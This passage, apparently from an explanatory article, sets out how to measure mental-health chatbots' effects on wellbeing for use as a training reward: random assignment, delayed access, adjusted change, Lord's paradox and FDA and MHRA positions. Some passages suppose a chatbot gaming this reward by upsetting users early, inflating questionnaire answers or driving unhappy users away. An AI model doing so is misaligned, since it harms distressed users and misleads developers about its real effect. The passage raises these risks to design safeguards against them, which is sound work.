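Random assignment is the strongest correction because it doesn't require guessing how users would have fared on their own. A company can randomly give new users one of two versions of its chatbot, or give some people the chatbot now and others later. Either way, the reward is the difference between the groups' average improvements.

### Random assignment as a source of reward

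In the earlier example, version A launched in spring and version B in November. A's reward was 1.8 points and B's was 3.2, although only A worked. If the company had pooled the two intakes and assigned versions randomly, both groups would have started at about 15 and recovered by 2.0 points unaided. A's reward would then have been 3.0 and B's 2.0. The 1.0-point difference is A's true effect.

Randomly assigning users to different versions of the chatbot makes nobody wait. It also controls for hope and gratitude better than a waiting list does, because everyone gets a chatbot and nobody needs to know which version it is. But it only measures how the versions compare with each other, so it would find no difference between two useless versions or between two that slowed recovery equally.

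Delaying access for some new users, chosen at random, provides a comparison group, which can be much smaller than half the users. Suppose 2,000 new users complete the four-week follow-up, and 200 of them were randomly assigned to wait until after it for access. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 5 points, the company could estimate the chatbot's average effect to within about 0.7 points either way (a 95% confidence interval), which is precise enough to distinguish a typical effect of 1.5 to 2 points from zero.

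The delay can be short if the aim is only to detect an effect. The women in the Mindsurf trial's control group waited six months, but the app's effect on depression was 0.31 standard deviations after one month and 0.27 after six. A one-month wait would have been long enough to detect an effect of similar size, but not to show that the benefit lasted.

Differences in who answers can still bias a randomised comparison. Angelucci and colleagues sent the women a weekly WhatsApp message asking them to pick a happy, neutral or sad face. The share who answered fell from 87% in the first week to 75% in the last, and non-response was 9 percentage points higher among women with the app. To estimate how much the missing answers could matter, the researchers calculated Lee bounds. If 82% of one group and 73% of the other reply, analysts discard 11% of the first group's answers so that the shares match.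 They do this once with the happiest answers and once with the saddest, and the two results mark the range in which the true effect should lie. A developer could use the lower end of that range as the reward, so that a version does not earn more reward by driving unhappy users away.

The main drawback is that the reward becomes coarse. Detecting a 1-point difference between two versions takes about 400 people per version and yields only one number, while training normally requires information about which individual replies were good. If changing a single reply moved the four-week score by a tenth of a point, detecting the difference would take about 40,000 people per option. A company can therefore use this method to choose between whole versions, but it can't realistically use it to grade individual replies.

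### Several measurements before first use

If a company has no comparison group, the next best option is to know more about its users than their score at sign-up. For example, Anna, Ben and Carla might all score 16 when they join, although Anna is having a bad fortnight, Ben is at his usual level and Carla is getting worse. Scores from a month earlier, such as 11 for Anna, 16 for Ben and 14 for Carla, would help the company tell them apart.

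One earlier score is still weak evidence, because Carla's 14 could reflect a good fortnight or the start of a decline. Three or four scores spread over several months would distinguish these better. Scores bunched together help less, as Senn pointed out. Making a new user wait seven days for a second questionnaire doesn't help much either. In the gradual-return model, someone who signs up 6 points above her usual score would still recover 2.8 points in the month after the second questionnaire, compared with 3.5 in the month after sign-up.

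Few users have older scores. A company could ask people at sign-up how they felt in an ordinary month, though someone in a terrible week may well remember that month as worse than it was. It could also send one-tap mood questions like those in the Mindsurf trial to people who register before they need help, such as employees whose firm has just bought the app. Angelucci and colleagues found that the trial's one-tap answers correlated strongly with scores on the longer questionnaires.

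Repeated baselines remove much of the recovery that comes from starting in a bad week, but not the effects of natural recovery, other help or hope. They also change who is in the data. People who have completed four forms before their first conversation are probably more patient, and perhaps less desperate, than the average person who downloads a support app.

### Rewarding only the departure from what was expected

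Adjusted change uses this history. A developer fits a model that predicts each person's follow-up score from her starting score and any other data recorded before she began, then rewards the chatbot only for the difference between the predicted and actual scores. With a prediction based only on her starting score, the reward for Ruth's case falls from 5 points to 2.6.

The same calculation reverses the result for the two versions launched in different seasons.

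| | Version A (spring) | Version B (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting score | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| Predicted follow-up without a chatbot | 11.2 | 14.8 |
| Actual follow-up | 10.2 | 14.8 |
| Before-and-after change | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Adjusted change | 1.0 | 0 |
| Adjusted change if the prediction comes from users only | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The predictions in the second row describe people without a chatbot, and the method's main limit is that a company rarely has data on such people. If it fits the model to its own users instead, the predictions include the chatbot's average effect, so the adjusted changes must average zero across all users, whatever the chatbot does. In the last row, version A still beats B by a full point, which is enough to choose between them. But the row would be the same if A slowed recovery by 1 point and B by 2.

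Even ranking the versions takes some care. The 0.5 and −0.5 come from a model that includes which version each person used. A model that leaves this out would attribute the slightly worse-than-expected results of people with high starting scores to those scores, when the real reason is that most of them got version B. If starting scores within each version have a standard deviation of 3 points, this mistake halves the gap between the versions. Fitting the model on people randomly assigned to a version avoids the problem. Fitting it on a delayed-access group does too, and also provides the missing zero point, which is the change expected without the system.

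Anna, Ben and Carla show why predictions should use each person's history. From their starting score alone, all three would be predicted to reach 13.6. If the chatbot helped each of them by 2 points, their adjusted changes would be 2.6, −0.4 and −2.4, so it would appear to help Anna and harm Carla. With predictions based on their histories (13, 16 and 18), the adjusted change would be the correct 2 points for each of them.

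In a randomised trial, adjustment mostly adds precision. Angelucci and colleagues estimated the effect of Mindsurf with a regression that included each woman's assigned group and, where available, her starting score on the same questionnaire. An algorithm picked other useful predictors from a list that included personality, income and earlier therapy. The gain can be modest. In the invented pool, adjusting for the starting score reduces the number of people needed for a comparison by about 8%. Perfect knowledge of everyone's usual level and current mood would reduce it by a little over a quarter.

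### Noisy starting scores and Lord's paradox

Adjusting for the starting score also goes wrong when the score is a noisy measure of how people felt. Suppose users decide to sign up according to how bad they really feel, and version B's users truly feel 6 points worse than version A's at the start. In the invented pool, where answering noise accounts for 5 of the 36 units of variance, that gap would shrink to 4.2 points in four weeks without treatment. The noise weakens the link between the first and second scores, so a model fitted to those scores predicts a gap of only 3.6. The adjustment therefore leaves a difference of 0.6 points that makes version B look worse, although neither version had any effect.

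Averaging two forms with independent errors would halve that shortfall. A developer who knows how noisy the questionnaire is can also correct the model for it. That correction suits people who chose to start because of how they felt, but it would be wrong for people admitted because their score passed a cut-off, since errors on the form helped to select them and will vanish at the follow-up. No single correction is exactly right for an app that attracts people in bad weeks and then screens them, because both kinds of selection affect its users.

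In 1967, Frederic Lord, a specialist in educational testing, described a deeper disagreement, now called Lord's paradox. He imagined a university that weighs its students in September and June to study the effect of its dining hall food. The men's average weight is the same on both dates, and so is the women's. Two statisticians analyze the data without arithmetic errors but reach different conclusions. One looks at the changes in average weight and concludes that the food had no effect on either sex. The other compares men and women who weighed the same in September, finds that the men were heavier on average by June, and concludes that the food affected the sexes differently.

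The same thing can happen with chatbots. Suppose version A's users have scored about 12 for years, version B's have scored about 18, and neither version works. Both averages stay the same, so before-and-after change correctly shows no effect for either version. Now take one person from each group who started at 15. The user of A was having a bad fortnight, and with a retest correlation of 0.6 her expected score at follow-up is 13.8. The user of B was having a good one, so her expected score rises to 16.2. An analysis that adjusts for the starting score would therefore report that B is 2.4 points worse.

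In the seasonal example, adjusted change gave the right answer and before-and-after change gave the wrong one, but here the reverse is true. Which method is right depends on whether the gap between the groups' starting scores was temporary or lasting, and an analyst can't tell that from two scores per person. Earlier scores would help. Assigning people by lottery would settle the question, because randomly assigned groups start with the same average and both methods then give the same answer, apart from chance.

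### Keeping the measurements away from the chatbot

All of these calculations assume that the chatbot did not affect the starting score, but a system trained on changes in wellbeing could learn to affect it. The remedy is mostly scheduling. The app gives the first questionnaire at sign-up, with fixed wording, before the first conversation, and the score cannot be changed afterwards. The follow-up goes out on a fixed date to everyone, including people who have deleted the app.

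The prediction should also use nothing recorded after the first conversation. If it used people's mood in the first week, a version of the chatbot that upset them that week would lower their predicted outcomes and earn a reward when they recovered. A chatbot could still raise scores on fixed forms, since repeatedly telling people how well they are doing may change how they answer. Outcomes that are harder to inflate this way, such as missed work, give some protection. Angelucci and colleagues found that women with Mindsurf missed 0.08 fewer days of work a week, 16% below the control group's average.

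Including the time between conversations keeps a system from being rewarded repeatedly for brief lifts in mood, as with the 20 points from Ruth's ten conversations. If the app instead asked for her mood at random waking hours during the month, and each 2-point lift lasted an hour, the ten lifts would raise her average by about 0.04 points. Mindsurf's weekly messages worked roughly like this, because they arrived on a schedule whether or not a woman had used the app. Women with access were 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to report feeling happy in the first week, and about 20 points more likely in weeks four to six. Without the control group, the change in women's answers would have included recovery as well.

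A more cautious option is to keep wellbeing data out of training and use it only to judge finished versions. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, who led the work on Therabot, told a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee that his team never trained the model on the trial's conversations, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). A developer who works this way can still learn from a trial's results, but the chatbot is never trained to use phrases that raise a questionnaire score.

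Choosing among versions is still a mild form of optimisation. A useless version can score highest by luck, so the winner should be tested against the current version again, with new users, before replacing it. If wellbeing data is kept out of training, a chatbot that learns only from experts' examples might never find helpful approaches the experts didn't think of.

### Is it wrong to make people wait?

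Delayed access withholds support from people in distress. Across the follow-up surveys in the Mindsurf trial, 62% of the women who were waiting had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 50% of those with the app. Severe depression was also more common among the women who were waiting. There were about 980 of them, so nearly 120 might have been better off with the app at any one time.

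But nobody knew this beforehand, and the experts the researchers consulted had predicted a much smaller benefit. Chatbots could also slow recovery, and before-and-after scores would not show it. There is a good case for making some people wait while the benefit is in doubt, but it weakens as evidence accumulates. Once a version has been shown to help, new versions should be compared with it, so nobody has to wait. Trials should never randomize people who need urgent help, and those who wait should remain free to seek care elsewhere.

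The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records the committee's view that waiting lists "may not be ideal controls" for trials of generative chatbots that treat depression. It also records the committee's support for stronger comparators and for outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, such as how well people function. A good comparator is also more ethical than a waiting list, because it gives the control group something useful.

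### Small effects and large noise

A company with a few hundred willing users can detect a chatbot's effect compared with no chatbot, despite the objection that the effect is too small to find among the ordinary ups and downs of mood. An effect of 1.5 to 2 points shows up with roughly 100 to 175 people per group. Academic studies have often been about that size. Hopkin, Coole and colleagues, in *Strength of Evidence to Support Decision-Making*, reviewed 78 studies of digital mental-health tools that had been considered by NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments. The median study enrolled 180 people and analysed 129.

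The sample-size objection is much stronger when the two versions are similar. If they differ by a quarter of a point, telling them apart takes more than 6,000 people per version, and many apps will never have that many who answer a follow-up. That doesn't make before-and-after change a better measure. It has the same noise, plus recovery, so a developer who relied on it would be choosing between the versions by chance or time of year. When the difference is that small, it may be more sensible to choose on other grounds, such as safety or cost.

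### Are comparison groups practical?

Of the 78 studies that Hopkin and colleagues reviewed, 42 were randomised and 20 had no comparison group. Among the rest, researchers compared the tool with ordinary care or another active treatment more often than with a waiting list. So comparison groups are feasible, though hiding who is in which group is harder. None of the studies was double-blind, and only one used a placebo. NICE has made 20 recommendations that allow use of a tool while its developers gather more evidence, which suggests that people can have access to a tool while it is properly tested.

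A staged launch makes it easier to separate the chatbot's effect from recovery. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, described this approach, called a stepped-wedge design, to the FDA's committee. A university might open a chatbot to one faculty each month, in random order, until everyone has it. Each month, researchers compare the faculties that have access with those that don't. Most organisations launch software in stages anyway. But students in the same faculty share exams and bad news, so a launch across four faculties gives far less information than randomising the same number of students individually.

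Chatbots also change constantly, and Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research told the same committee that evaluating such systems is nearly impossible. By the time a year-long trial ends, the version it tested may well no longer exist. Randomised releases partly solve this problem: the developer always gives a small random share of new users one frozen older version and compares every update with it. Jacobson proposed that developers do this kind of continuous testing themselves while the FDA audits their methods. Both ideas depend on developers being honest about which comparisons they report.

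Regulators have so far given more advice than rules. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), which states that it isn't guidance, explains that trials of behavioural treatments are typically randomised, with a sham or active control, because so many people improve on a placebo. Ideally the control matches the product in everything except the part meant to treat the illness. At the meeting, an FDA official asked for suggestions about what a reasonable control group for a generative chatbot would be, according to the legal news service Law360. In August 2026 the agency published a further discussion paper, with 26 questions about generative AI in medical devices. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that this paper isn't guidance either.

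Britain is closer to a written standard. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has sponsored a code of practice for clinical studies of digital mental-health tools. The code covers the choice of control group and the length of follow-up. According to the MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*, a public consultation took place in June 2026 and the code will appear early in 2027.

Many support chatbots fall outside such rules because their makers present them as wellness products. Thomas Hull of Slingshot, which makes Ash, urged the FDA's committee not to support overly prescriptive new rules for low-risk wellness products. The British code, BSI's *PAS 709:2026 Digital healthcare* (2026), covers software that counts as a medical device, but a note says the code might also be useful for products that don't, including AI. Makers of those products can still choose whether to compare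 versions by randomly assigning users to them.
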